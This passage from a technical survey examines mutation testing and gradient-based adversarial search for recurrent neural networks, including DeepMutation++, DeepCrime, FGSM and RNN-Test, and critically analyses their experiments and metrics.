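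| Review | Mutants answering "complaint" | Mutants answering "praise" | Killing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie is not awesome | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| This movie is horrible | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The segment-level score applies the same idea to the part of the input that the network reads in one step, here a single word. The tester disturbs the memory at that word in ten different ways, lets the network finish reading, and counts how often the answer changes. Doing this for each word of the first review takes 50 runs:

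| Word disturbed | This | movie | is | not | awesome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers out of ten | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Segment score | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A pattern like this would be plausible, since a disturbance at "not" can leave the network counting "awesome" as praise.

Ten mutants give only a rough estimate. If half of all possible mutants would change the answer, the score from ten random ones has a standard error of 16 percentage points. With 200 mutants, the standard error falls to 3.5 points.

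In ordinary mutation testing, a test that kills many mutants is a good test. Hu and colleagues also read a high killing score as a sign that the network is fragile on that input. The two readings are compatible because, as Ma and colleagues explain, inputs near the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from those that get another, kill the most mutants. Altering the weights moves the boundary slightly, so an input close to it can easily end up on the other side.

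### Experiments on film reviews

*Robustness Analysis*, a page on the DeepMutation++ website, describes experiments on an LSTM and a GRU network that classify IMDB reviews. Hu and colleagues made 200 static mutants of each network and calculated the killing score of every test review. To check the scores, they used a gradient attack, which repeatedly makes the small change most likely to alter the answer. They assumed that a network is less robust on a review if the attack succeeds in fewer rounds.

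On 200 randomly chosen reviews, the killing score correlated significantly with the number of rounds. On the LSTM, the 100 reviews with the highest scores took 1.18 rounds on average, compared with 16.38 for the 100 with the lowest scores.

The segment-level test used 50 reviews that the original network classified correctly. The researchers disturbed the state 100 times at each segment to calculate its score. Then they attacked each segment separately, with steps ten times as large as before. Segments with higher scores took significantly fewer rounds to attack.

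These results are good evidence that the killing score measures how close the network is to changing its answer. They also show that disturbing the memory at a word and changing the word's vector tend to reveal the same weak points, which was not obvious in advance. The random sample of 200 is more informative than the contrast between 1.18 and 16.38, because comparing the two ends of a ranking makes almost any relationship look strong.

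The attack changed numbers in steps of 0.001, so it must have altered the vectors that represent the words, and the result may not correspond to any sequence of real words. For the highest-scoring reviews, 1.18 rounds would change each number by about 0.0012 at most. Those reviews were already very close to the decision boundary, and the network may already have misclassified some of them. Earlier work on images had shown that inputs a network misclassifies also tend to have high killing scores, and an "attack" on such a review needs little or no change to the input.

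The network's output, a single score, might be as good a measure as the mutants, and reading it takes one run instead of 200. A review whose score barely makes it a complaint is probably close to the boundary. The tool's website includes no comparison of the two measures, so the experiments don't show whether the mutants add any information beyond the score.

Position could also explain part of the segment-level result. A disturbance at the first word may fade over the rest of the review, but one at the last word has no time to. Late segments would then have higher killing scores and quicker attacks, whatever words they contained. Comparing segments at the same distance from the end would remove this effect.

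The networks were also unusual in one respect. DeepMutation++'s *Runtime Analysis* gives the LSTM network three layers and 2,561,051 parameters. That is exactly the size of a network with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, 128 numbers for each word and an LSTM whose hidden state has *two* entries:

$$
20{,}000 \times 128 \;+\; 4\,(130 \times 2 + 2) \;+\; 3 = 2{,}561{,}051.
$$

If this reconstruction is right, a disturbance to the hidden state affected half or all of the network's short-term memory at once. Networks with hundreds of hidden-state entries may spread information more widely and respond less sharply.

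### Choosing where to attack

A killing score is most directly useful for deciding which seeds to mutate first. If the gradient attack is typical, high-scoring reviews should produce failures with much less effort than low-scoring ones. But if a tester uses only high-scoring seeds, the adversary rate will be high and will reflect the network's weakest inputs rather than its usual behaviour.

The killing score also takes more computation than the gradient attack. It needed 200 runs for every review, while the attack needed about 33 passes for each of the 100 most resistant reviews, counting the one forward and one backward pass in each round. Anyone who can alter a network's weights can nearly always calculate its gradients, so attacking every seed would usually take less computation than predicting which attacks will be easy. The killing score is more useful when the tester plans to use slow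 random mutation, perhaps because the allowed changes are word replacements that a gradient attack cannot make directly.

Segment scores can save more effort, because they narrow a 500-word review down to a few places worth changing. In text, however, the highest scores will often fall on words such as "not" and "awesome", and deleting one of those usually causes the oracle to raise a false alarm. Segment scores therefore work best with changes that preserve meaning, such as correcting or introducing a misspelling.

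### Generating inputs that kill mutants

DeepMetis (2021), by Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, combines both kinds of mutation. As Kim, Humbatova and colleagues explain in *MuFF* (2025), DeepMetis starts with a set of tests and a set of mutants trained with deliberate faults, then searches for new inputs that raise the share of mutants the tests detect.

Suppose the existing reviews cannot distinguish a network from a mutant trained on half as much data. The search would look for a review that the original classifies correctly and the mutant misclassifies. Engineers could use this review later to check whether retraining the network has gone wrong, although it doesn't reveal a failure in the original.

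An RNN version could keep testRNN's loop and replace its fitness function with the number of mutant networks that an input kills. It would need reliable labels even more than testRNN does. If mutating a review reverses its meaning without anyone noticing, the search could keep an input that the faulty mutant network classifies correctly and the original network gets wrong.

### Flagging adversarial examples at run time

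*Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong et al., 2018) uses what is in effect the killing score to screen inputs to a deployed network. Attacks usually change an input as little as possible, so the altered input tends to lie just past the decision boundary. Slightly mutated copies of the network should therefore disagree about it more often than about a normal input.

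They tested this on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When they inverted 1% of the neurons in the digit network, an average of 1.3% of the mutants classified a normal image differently from the original network. The figure was 48% for images from a simple gradient attack and 12% for images from an attack that keeps the change very small. It was 15% for ordinary images that the network had misclassified, so the method can also detect some natural errors.

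The detector runs mutants one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. After $n$ mutants, of which $z$ changed the answer, it calculates

$$
\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z},
$$

where $p_0$ is a rate of change slightly above a threshold and $p_1$ is one slightly below it. A small ratio means that the high rate explains the results better. With the error limits that Wang and colleagues chose, the detector flags the input when the ratio falls to 1/19 and passes it as normal when the ratio reaches 19.

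With neuron inversion, the detector caught 96.4% of adversarial digits after an average of 74 mutants, and 90.6% of adversarial photographs after 86. But it also flagged 10.3% of normal digits and 26% of normal photographs. If one photograph in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would raise about 260 false alarms to catch at most one attack. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

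Normal inputs also need the most runs. In the settings for digits, $p_0$ is about 4.9% and $p_1$ about 4.0%. Fifteen changed answers in a row are enough to flag an image, but the ratio reaches 19 only after about 320 mutants have all agreed with the original. Almost every input in service would be normal, so a typical input would need hundreds of runs, not 74. Each run takes under a millisecond on these small networks, and the mutants can be prepared in advance, but hundreds of runs per input would be hard to manage on a large model.

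An attacker who knows about the detector could also make a larger change to push the input well past the boundary, where mutants should seldom disagree if Wang and colleagues' explanation is right. Their experiments covered only image classifiers. For an RNN, dynamic mutants might make the check more precise by locating the word or sound where the answer became unstable.

### Do mutants resemble real faults?

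The original claim for model mutation was that test sets that kill many mutants are also good at finding real faults. Ma and colleagues supported this by comparing pairs of equally sized test sets, one drawn evenly from ten classes and the other mostly from a single class. The even sets scored higher in every comparison, partly because the score counts the classes in which each mutant makes a new error, which penalises sets with few examples of most classes. The mutants' average error rate, which doesn't depend on counting classes, was also higher on the even sets, but often only slightly.

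Ma and colleagues state that their operators are not meant to imitate human mistakes. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, regard this as the main weakness, since no engineer accidentally shuffles the weights of a trained neuron. They examined three collections of real faults in deep learning systems, excluded faults that simply crash the program, and derived 35 operators, 24 of which are in their tool. These operators make changes such as mislabelling or removing training data, lowering the learning rate, shortening the training or choosing the wrong activation function. The tool then trains the network again.

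Humbatova and colleagues compared the two tools by their sensitivity to the quality of the tests. For each network they took the normal test set as the strong one and made a weak one, which for classifiers meant keeping only the inputs on which the network was fully confident. Sensitivity is the share of the mutation score that disappears with the weaker tests:

$$
\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{strong}} - \text{score}_{\text{weak}}}{\text{score}_{\text{strong}}}.
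$$

DeepCrime was more sensitive on all four networks, but differences in scoring might have caused some of the gap. DeepMutation++ averaged the killing scores of individual inputs, while DeepCrime counted the faults that a whole test set could detect. Kim and colleagues later repeated the comparison with DeepCrime's score for both tools and added a third tool of their own, MuFF.

| Network | DeepMutation++ (2021) | DeepCrime (2021) | DeepMutation++ (2025) | DeepCrime (2025) | MuFF (2025) |
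|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14% | 88% | 20% | 85% | 100% |
| Speaker recognition | 27% | 45% | 7% | 47% | 92% |
| Steering a car | 3% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 89% |
| Direction of gaze | 17% | 33% | 1% | 26% | 29% |

DeepCrime keeps its advantage over DeepMutation++ under the common score, but MuFF's results weaken the case that realistic faults explain it. MuFF alters trained weights, as DeepMutation++ does, and its operators don't come from real faults. They multiply a small share of the weights by $1 - \lambda$, and the tool searches for a $\lambda$ that makes the mutant barely detectable. DeepMutation++'s gentlest operator, which adds noise to weights, also scored 97% on digits, while its operators that shuffle, switch, block or invert neurons scored about 1% or less.

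Sensitivity seems to be higher for mutants that are hard to kill. The weak test sets for classifiers contain only inputs far from the decision boundary, and a gentle mutant misclassifies only inputs near it, so a weak set almost by definition fails to kill that mutant. Being hard to kill is a useful property in a mutant, but it is not evidence that tests which kill the mutant will find real faults.

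Whether mutants resemble real mistakes matters a great deal if a team uses a mutation score to decide that its tests are good enough. It matters less for finding fragile inputs, because random noise can measure how close an input is to a decision boundary without resembling any mistake.

The two comparisons included no recurrent networks, so they provide no evidence about DeepMutation++'s nine operators for states and gates. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) examines mutants from both tools but also leaves out these operators.

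### What is the program, and what is the test?

In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) object to the analogy with ordinary software. Classical mutation testing relies on the hypotheses that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so realistic faults are small, and that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

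Neither transfers easily to a neural network. An optimisation procedure sets the weights directly, and nobody can say how close the resulting network is to "correct", since a perfect score on the training data usually indicates overfitting. It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Training the same network twice on the same data changes nearly every weight, while altering one important neuron may have a larger effect than altering many unimportant ones.

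Panichella and Liem compare training to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then revises the code until it passes them. The training data correspond to the tests, and the trained network corresponds to the program. By this analogy, a tool that mislabels training examples changes the tests, whereas mutation testing is supposed to change the program. Only changes to a trained network clearly fit the classical scheme, but they are unrealistic because no training procedure suddenly duplicates a layer.

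One reply, which Ma and colleagues share, is that engineers write the training program and assemble the data, so their mistakes occur there, whatever those mistakes are called. This is a good defence of DeepCrime as a way to simulate faults, but it doesn't restore the two hypotheses. Without them, a high mutation score shows only that the tests detect the faults on the list, and we need separate evidence that they would detect others.

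They also argue that programmers improve ordinary software in small steps, so a test suite tuned to one version remains useful for the next, whereas a machine learning team often replaces the whole model. Tests selected because they kill mutants of an LSTM may therefore have no special value for its successor.

### When the same mutation gives a different mutant

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so a retrained mutant may differ from the original even if the deliberate fault had no effect. DeepCrime therefore trains both versions 20 times and counts the mutant as killed only if their accuracies differ significantly and by at least half a standard deviation. This remedy is sound but requires a lot of computation, and the DeepCrime study needed 13,400 training runs for five networks.

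Tambon (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that whether a mutant is judged killed can still vary between repetitions. The framework replaces this binary verdict with a probabilistic criterion based on Bayesian estimation. Tambon also examines how the error shrinks as more copies are trained, and evaluates the framework on three models and eight mutation operators.

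Altering a trained network avoids retraining, but the resulting mutants still vary randomly. Kim and colleagues applied the same DeepMutation++ operator twice to one digit network and got two mutants whose accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. For the networks that steer a car and estimate gaze, most mutants were still unstable after 100 copies, meaning that the standard error of the average performance was above 5% of the average.

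DeepMutation++ averages its RNN scores over 200 mutants, which removes much of the noise from the operators, provided that the accuracy filter has discarded the most extreme mutants. The averaging does not remove randomness from the original training. A review that looks fragile on one LSTM might look secure on another that the same program trained on the same data. Only repeating the whole analysis on several trained copies would show which reviews are fragile in general.

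### Cheaper and more realistic mutants

MuFF handles the instability by using 20 trained copies of the original and making more mutants until their average performance settles. Generating a mutant takes an average of 339 seconds, including this check and the search for a barely detectable change. DeepMutation++, which does no such checks, takes 23 seconds, and DeepCrime takes 20,545 seconds, or nearly six hours.

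*On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (Lyons and Ghanbari, 2025) tests two ways to reduce the time spent running mutants, using eight small image classifiers. Grouping similar neurons and mutating each group together cut the time by about 70%, but the mutation score was off by 27% on average. Grouping similar mutants and running one from each group cut the time by 35%, with an average error of 2%. The second method is safer, since an error of 27% could easily change a judgement about the tests.

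*Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* avoids this trade-off by storing and reusing results. In a layered network, it can reuse the outputs of all layers before the mutated one, because they are the same as in the original. An RNN gains much less from this with static mutants, because an altered recurrent weight affects the network from the first words onwards. For dynamic mutants, however, a tool could save the original network's state after every word and start each mutated run at the word where the mutation takes effect. Over all positions in a review, this would roughly halve the number of steps without changing any score.

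*TensorMutation* (2026) tries to produce mutants as realistic as DeepCrime's without DeepCrime's retraining. It learns from DeepCrime mutants how a fault in the training program changes the final weights. Each neuron in the mutant must correspond to one in the original, so the approach excludes faults in weight initialization, which give the mutant an unrelated starting point. It covers 11 of DeepCrime's operators. A version for LSTMs would let a tester examine, for example, how too little training alters the forget gate. That change is closer to a real fault than clearing the gate at a chosen word.

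## How does gradient-based search work, and how does mutation compare with it?

Gradient-based search uses the network's derivatives to calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most. On images and sound, it needs much smaller changes or many fewer runs than random mutation. Its advantage is smaller on text, because the calculated change rarely corresponds to a real word. In one published comparison on handwritten digits, the gradient method performed far better than mutation, but the headline figures greatly exaggerate the difference.

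### One step along the gradient

When a network is trained, the training program uses derivatives to calculate how a measure of error, called the cost, would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the cost. Gradient-based search keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the cost would change with each number in the input, and adjusts the input to increase the cost.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. For an input $x$ with the right answer $y$ and a cost $J$, the changed input is

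$$
x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right).
$$

Every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$, up where the derivative of the cost is positive and down where it is negative. If the cost were linear, no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel would raise it more.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of the changed images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%, though people can still read such images easily.

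The method works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose the derivative of a network's score with respect to each of 784 pixels has magnitude 0.1. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction then changes the score by $784 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.78$. This argument requires the network to behave almost linearly over small distances. Goodfellow and colleagues think that most networks do, and they list LSTMs among the designs deliberately kept close to linear to make training easier.

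### Derivatives through time

Programs calculate derivatives with the chain rule, which needs a series of operations without loops, and an RNN's memory is a loop. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved this by unrolling the network, so that each word gets its own copy of the same step. If $s$ is the score after the last word, $T$, then the effect of word $t$ on the score is

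$$
\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_T}\;\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.
$$

For an LSTM, $h$ stands for the hidden state and the cell state together. The rightmost factor describes how the word changes the memory when the network reads it. The middle factors describe how the memory at each step affects the memory at the next, and the leftmost factor describes how the final memory affects the score. In "This movie is not awesome", "awesome" has no middle factors, "not" has one and "This" has four. The program starts at the end of the review and reuses the product as it moves back, so a single backward pass gives the derivatives for every word.

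Unrolling the network causes problems for coverage metrics but not for gradient-based search, because the tester computes new derivatives for each review and never has to match layers between reviews.

Papernot and colleagues also used the derivatives to choose which steps of an input sequence to change. They trained a small RNN on artificial ten-step sequences in which each output depended on the input one or two steps earlier. To alter the outputs at steps 5 and 8, they needed large changes only to the inputs at steps 4 and 6. They show this for one example and leave a fuller evaluation to later work.

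*Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that calculates the change to each input as it arrives, whereas a backward pass can start only after the sequence ends. The method treats the attack as a control theory problem and takes the same amount of time at every step. A tester could therefore use it on live data, such as sensor readings.

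### Turning a derivative into a word

A network receives each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Only the lists that belong to words are valid inputs, so the tester cannot simply add a calculated change to a word, as with a pixel. Papernot and colleagues tested an LSTM that classified film reviews, with a dictionary of 10,000 words and 128 numbers for each word. Their search works as follows:

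1. Pick a word in the review.
2. For each of its 128 numbers, find whether an increase or a decrease would lower the score of the network's current answer.
3. Find the dictionary word that differs from the present word in the directions closest to these.
4. Make the replacement, and repeat with other words until the answer changes.

The search changed the network's answer on all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews averaging 71.06 words. The network had classified all of these reviews correctly but only 78% of new ones, so it had partly memorised the training set, and the number of replacements might differ for unfamiliar reviews.

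In one example, the search turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". The result is ungrammatical, but a reader would still take it as a complaint, so the model's changed answer is a real failure. Other cases are more doubtful. Changing nine words out of 71 alters 13% of the words, well over testRNN's limit of 5%, and a complaint with nine strongly positive words may no longer be clearly a complaint. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that the grammar and meaning of the changed reviews need more work.

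Rounding to a real word loses much of the calculated change. Suppose the signs of the 128 differences were as random as coin tosses. A typical word would match the calculated direction on 64 of them, and the best of 10,000 words on only about 86. Real embeddings are not random, so the figure will differ, but the best available word can still be a poor match. Comparing signs also ignores how large the differences are.

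Newer methods estimate the effect of each possible replacement directly. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the embeddings of the two words, the estimated change in the score is

$$
\Delta s \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}.
$$

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* how search tools use this kind of estimate, which dates from 2018. A tool shortlists promising replacements, runs the network on some of them and keeps the best. A 71-word review with a 10,000-word dictionary has about 710,000 possible single-word replacements. One backward pass can rank them all, whereas trying them would take a separate run for each.

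### Why random noise needs changes 28 times as large

The gradient's advantage over random noise comes from its direction. If the score is linear near the input, a change $r$ moves it by $g \cdot r$, where $g$ is the gradient. A change of length $\rho$ along the gradient then moves the score by $\rho \lVert g \rVert$, while a change of the same length in a random direction moves it by $\rho \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the gradient.

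The input has $d$ numbers, so there are $d$ directions at right angles to one another. The squared cosines of the angles between the gradient and these directions always add up to 1. The average squared cosine for a random direction is therefore $1/d$, and a typical cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. This gives

$$
\frac{\text{effect along the gradient}}{\text{typical effect of a random change}} = \frac{\rho\lVert g\rVert}{\rho\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}.
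$$

A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has $d = 784$, so the ratio is 28. In the earlier example, moving each pixel by 0.01 up or down at random would typically change the score by 0.028 instead of 0.78, and half the time in the wrong direction.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result: for a linear classifier, the random change needed to alter the answer is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest change that alters it. The result extends to other classifiers if the decision boundary is flat enough. They also proved that the factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$ for a search that looks for the best change within a random set of $m$ directions. When they measured this factor on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each, the averages were within 10% of the prediction, even with $m$ as small as a hundredth of $d$. Franceschi (2018),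 in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, found the same $\sqrt{d}$ scaling for Gaussian noise, which is what testRNN adds to images. Both studies tested ordinary image classifiers, so they don't confirm that an LSTM's decision boundary is flat enough.

Repeating the random change many times helps less than one might expect. If the linear approximation holds for the digit images, these are the chances that a single noisy copy gets a different answer:

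| Length of the noise, as a multiple of the distance to the decision boundary | Chance of a changed answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 7 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 10 | about 1 in 390 |
| 14 | about 1 in 44 |
| 28 | about 1 in 6 |

testRNN's main experiment on digits allowed an average of 50 tries per seed. If the tool spread them evenly, noise would usually have succeeded only on seeds whose nearest boundary was within about a fourteenth of the noise's length. This would explain why random mutation made only 18 of the 200 seeds fail. The other 182 were not necessarily much more robust, and a search along the gradient might have broken many of them with a smaller change.

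A tester who can read the network's score but not its derivatives can overcome mutation's disadvantage with extra runs. Measuring the score after a tiny step in each of $k$ random directions takes $k + 1$ runs. Combining the $k$ steps in the best proportions then reduces the disadvantage from a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ to $\sqrt{d/k}$. For a digit image, 100 directions reduce the factor from 28 to 2.8, and 784 directions eliminate the disadvantage. The gradient method gets the same information from one forward and one backward pass.

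This kind of search needs feedback about the answer. testRNN's targeted mutation doesn't use any, so the candidates it keeps may be no closer to an error.

In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, random noise was so weak that training a network on it gave almost no protection against FGSM. Training on images altered by FGSM cut the network's error rate on new FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. After training on images with random noise of the same maximum size, the error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

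### When the gradient misleads

The $\sqrt{d}$ argument applies when changes are small, inputs are continuous and the tester can calculate the network's derivatives. Often, at least one of these conditions does not hold in RNN testing.

**Saturated gates.** An LSTM gate with the value $\sigma$ has the slope $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, which is 0.25 when the gate is half open and about 0.001 when it is at 0.999. Judging by the gradient, changing the current word would barely affect a gate at 0.999. This is true of a tiny change, but replacing the word may be a large one. The combined input to the gate is about 6.9, and a different word could reduce it to zero, which would halve the gate's value. Random replacement can find such a word even though the gradient gives no reason to try it.

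A small derivative is sometimes accurate, however. If the forget gate averages 0.95 over 100 steps, the cell state directly carries forward only about 0.6% of its initial contents. The derivative for an early word is then small because the effect of a small change to that word fades over those steps.

Gradient-based search is harder to apply to inputs that cannot change gradually, such as text and molecules. For text, the tester has to replace the calculated change with the nearest suitable word. Molecules are worse, because following the gradient would usually lead to an invalid string or to a different molecule, for which testRNN's oracle has no expected answer. A molecule has a limited number of valid spellings, so it makes sense to sample them at random. Random mutation already produced failures from nearly all the molecule seeds.

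A tester who can only send inputs to a commercial service cannot calculate derivatives. A common substitute is to delete each word in turn and see which deletion lowers the score most. For a 500-word review, this takes 500 runs just to choose the first word to change. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes a faster method that deletes half the text at a time and keeps dividing whichever half lowers the score more when deleted. That would take about 18 runs, two for each of nine divisions, but it can miss words with subtle influence. The paper's own method divides the text into an adjustable number of parts to balance speed against thoroughness.

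Some services return only the answer, without a score, so a tester learns nothing from a deletion unless it changes the answer. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares methods for this harder case with a limited number of queries, and the networks it attacks include an LSTM that reads text word by word.

### RNN-Test's contradictory memory

*RNN-Test*, by Jianmin Guo, Yue Zhao and colleagues (a different Guo from the author of the coverage survey), combines gradient-based search with coverage. FGSM tries to increase the network's error. RNN-Test instead tries to put the network's memory into an inconsistent state, and it doesn't need to know the right answer. For a chosen time step $t$, it looks for a change to the input that increases

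$$
\sum_{l}\left(h^{l}_{t-1} + c^{l}_{t} - h^{l}_{t}\right) + \sum_{k} e_k .
$$

The first sum runs over the network's layers. In an LSTM, the new hidden state $h_t$ normally rises with the cell state $c_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. RNN-Test tries to break this pattern by raising $c_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ while lowering $h_t$. The second sum adds a few entries of the hidden state or cell state that are close to meeting a test condition not yet met. RNN-Test takes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the input and uses it to change the input.

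RNN-Test lets the user choose one of two coverage metrics to guide the search. Hidden-state coverage counts how many entries of the hidden state have been the largest in their vector at a given step, because the largest entry probably has the most influence on the prediction. Cell-state coverage divides the possible values of $\tanh(c_t)$ into five ranges and counts how many entries have fallen into each range.

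The objective does not guarantee an inconsistent memory. Since $h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$, the part of the expression that depends on one entry of the cell state is $c - o\tanh(c)$. Its slope with respect to $c$ is $1 - o(1 - \tanh^2 c)$, which is positive because the output gate $o$ is below 1. The search can therefore improve its objective by pushing the cell state up, even if the hidden state rises with it in the normal way. This may still cause errors, but they would come from unusually high values in the memory rather than from an inconsistent one.

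For speech, the tool adds the calculated change to the recording. For text, it changes one word or character. It moves the embedding along the gradient in growing steps until the nearest valid embedding belongs to a different word or character, then substitutes that one. Unlike the method of Papernot and colleagues, this accounts for distance as well as direction.

### What RNN-Test found on text and speech

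The RNN-Test paper compares its method with random changes and with FGSM on three systems: a language model that predicts the next word, a spell checker and the DeepSpeech speech recogniser. The success rate is the share of changed inputs on which the system performs worse. Perplexity measures a language model's uncertainty, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

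| System and measure | Unchanged | Random | FGSM | RNN-Test, hidden-state coverage | RNN-Test, cell-state coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, perplexity | 150 | 230 | 240 | 285 | 277 |
| Spell checker, success rate | – | 64.58% | 73.61% | 73.61% | 76.39% |
| Speech, success rate | – | 40.67% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Speech, word errors | 5.50 | 5.35 | 6.65 | 8.10 | 7.80 |

The $\sqrt{d}$ argument predicts this contrast between speech and text. A few seconds of sound contain tens of thousands of numbers, all of which can change slightly, so the gradient has a large advantage. On speech, random noise slightly reduced average word errors, from 5.50 to 5.35, so its success rate of 40.67% reflects recordings that got worse by chance while others got better. On the language model, random replacement increased perplexity by 80 and FGSM increased it by 90, so choosing a word at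 random was nearly as damaging as following the gradient.

Perplexity is a poor oracle for this purpose. RNN-Test changed "no it was n't black monday" to "no it was n't black $", which raised the perplexity from 260 to 514. FGSM produced "no it was n't black co.", which raised it to 376. A good language model should be less certain after a nonsensical phrase, so higher perplexity may mean only that RNN-Test found a stranger word. The spell checker and the speech recogniser give better evidence because their outputs can still be compared with a correct one.

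The samples are very small. The speech results come from 20 recordings, so each recording accounts for five percentage points, and RNN-Test's lead over FGSM is two recordings. The difference between FGSM and random noise is much too large to be explained by the small sample. The spell checker's success rates all fit a denominator of 72 or 144, although the developers prepared 160 sentences. If the denominator is 72, RNN-Test's best result is only two sentences better than FGSM's.

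It is also unclear how much coverage contributes. With coverage as its only objective, *RNN-Test* had a success rate on speech of 40% with one metric and 55% with the other, close to the result for random noise. On the spell checker, the cell-state metric alone gave the best result, 77.78%. Adding either metric to FGSM did not change its 90% success rate on speech. The published tables have no results for the inconsistency objective without coverage, which would show what coverage adds to the full tool.

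The developers found only weak positive correlations, and some negative ones, between the coverage a method reached and the damage it caused. They conclude that testers should not pursue higher coverage for its own sake. The evidence for the weak link is limited because they don't report the correlation values. The methods' coverage also mostly differed by less than 5%, which would make even a real relationship hard to detect.

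### The head-to-head on handwritten digits

RNN-Test's developers also compared it with testRNN. These are the figures they published, with a final row calculated from them:

| | testRNN, random mutation | testRNN, targeted mutation | RNN-Test, cell-state coverage | RNN-Test, hidden-state coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Failures | 26 | 63 | 279 | 348 |
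| Adversary rate | 1.3% | 3.15% | 55.8% | 69.6% |
| Average change | 1.051 | 4.028 | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Largest possible share of the 500 seeds that failed | 5.2% | 12.6% | 55.8% | 69.6% |

RNN-Test's adversary rates are 18 to 54 times testRNN's, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the two tools count test cases differently. testRNN counts every mutated image as a test case, whether or not it fools the network. RNN-Test works on one seed until it succeeds, then moves to the next, and reports one test case per seed. Its 69.6% is the share of seeds for which it found a failure, while testRNN's 1.3% is the share of mutated images that fooled the network.

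A fairer comparison counts failing seeds for both tools. According to *RNN-Test*, both sets of results started from 500 original images, which gave testRNN an average of four tries per image. Even if every testRNN failure came from a different image, only 26 images failed under random mutation and 63 under targeted mutation. On this basis, RNN-Test's lead is at least fourfold. The final version of the testRNN paper, with 50 tests per seed, reports failures on 9% of seeds for random mutation and 16% for targeted mutation, still far below RNN-Test's rates.

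Even this comparison is imperfect, because RNN-Test's developers copied testRNN's figures from its paper and did not run the tool. The two teams also tested different networks. testRNN's had two LSTM layers and classified 98.7% of new digits correctly, while RNN-Test's had one layer and classified 96.9% correctly, so its error rate was more than twice as high. A less accurate network may also be easier to fool. The oracles may differ too, since testRNN rejects any image beyond its distance limit and RNN-Test's developers do not mention a limit for this experiment. They also do not say how many gradient steps they allowed for each seed.

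The direction of the result is still believable. RNN-Test found many more failures than targeted mutation, using changes less than half as large. Given the geometry, the gradient should have a large advantage on 784-pixel images, and differences between the networks are unlikely to account for all of a fourfold gap. However, 69.6% against 1.3% is not a reliable measure of that advantage.

### Are random failures more varied?

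Huang and colleagues accept that gradient attacks find failures. Their objection is that the failures are too similar, because every search from the same seed moves in much the same direction. They support this with the diversity score on which testRNN beat DeepStellar, calculated for failures from two digit images on one network:

| Seed | testRNN | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.277 | −0.598 |
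| 2 | −0.289 | −0.556 |

The score is minus the average cosine between the changes in each pair of failures, and it has a simpler form. If $u_i$ is the change in failure $i$, scaled to a length of 1, then

$$
\text{Diversity}(T) = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i \cdot u_j = -\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} u_i \right\rVert^2 .
$$

The score is therefore minus the squared length of the average direction, and that length is small when the changes cancel out. The score cannot be positive, although Huang and colleagues give its range as −1 to 1. For the first seed, the length is 0.77 for the gradient attack and 0.53 for testRNN, so the gradient attack's changes are clearly more alike.

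But different changes may not reveal different weaknesses. If the decision boundary near a seed is almost flat, as Fawzi and colleagues found for image networks, only the part of a change that points towards the boundary affects the answer. When a random change is 14 times as long as the distance to the boundary and only just crosses it, this part makes up about half a percent of the squared length, so the diversity score depends almost entirely on the part that doesn't affect the answer. A thousand noisy copies of a 3 could get a high diversity score even if they all cross the same stretch of boundary and the network classifies every one as an 8.

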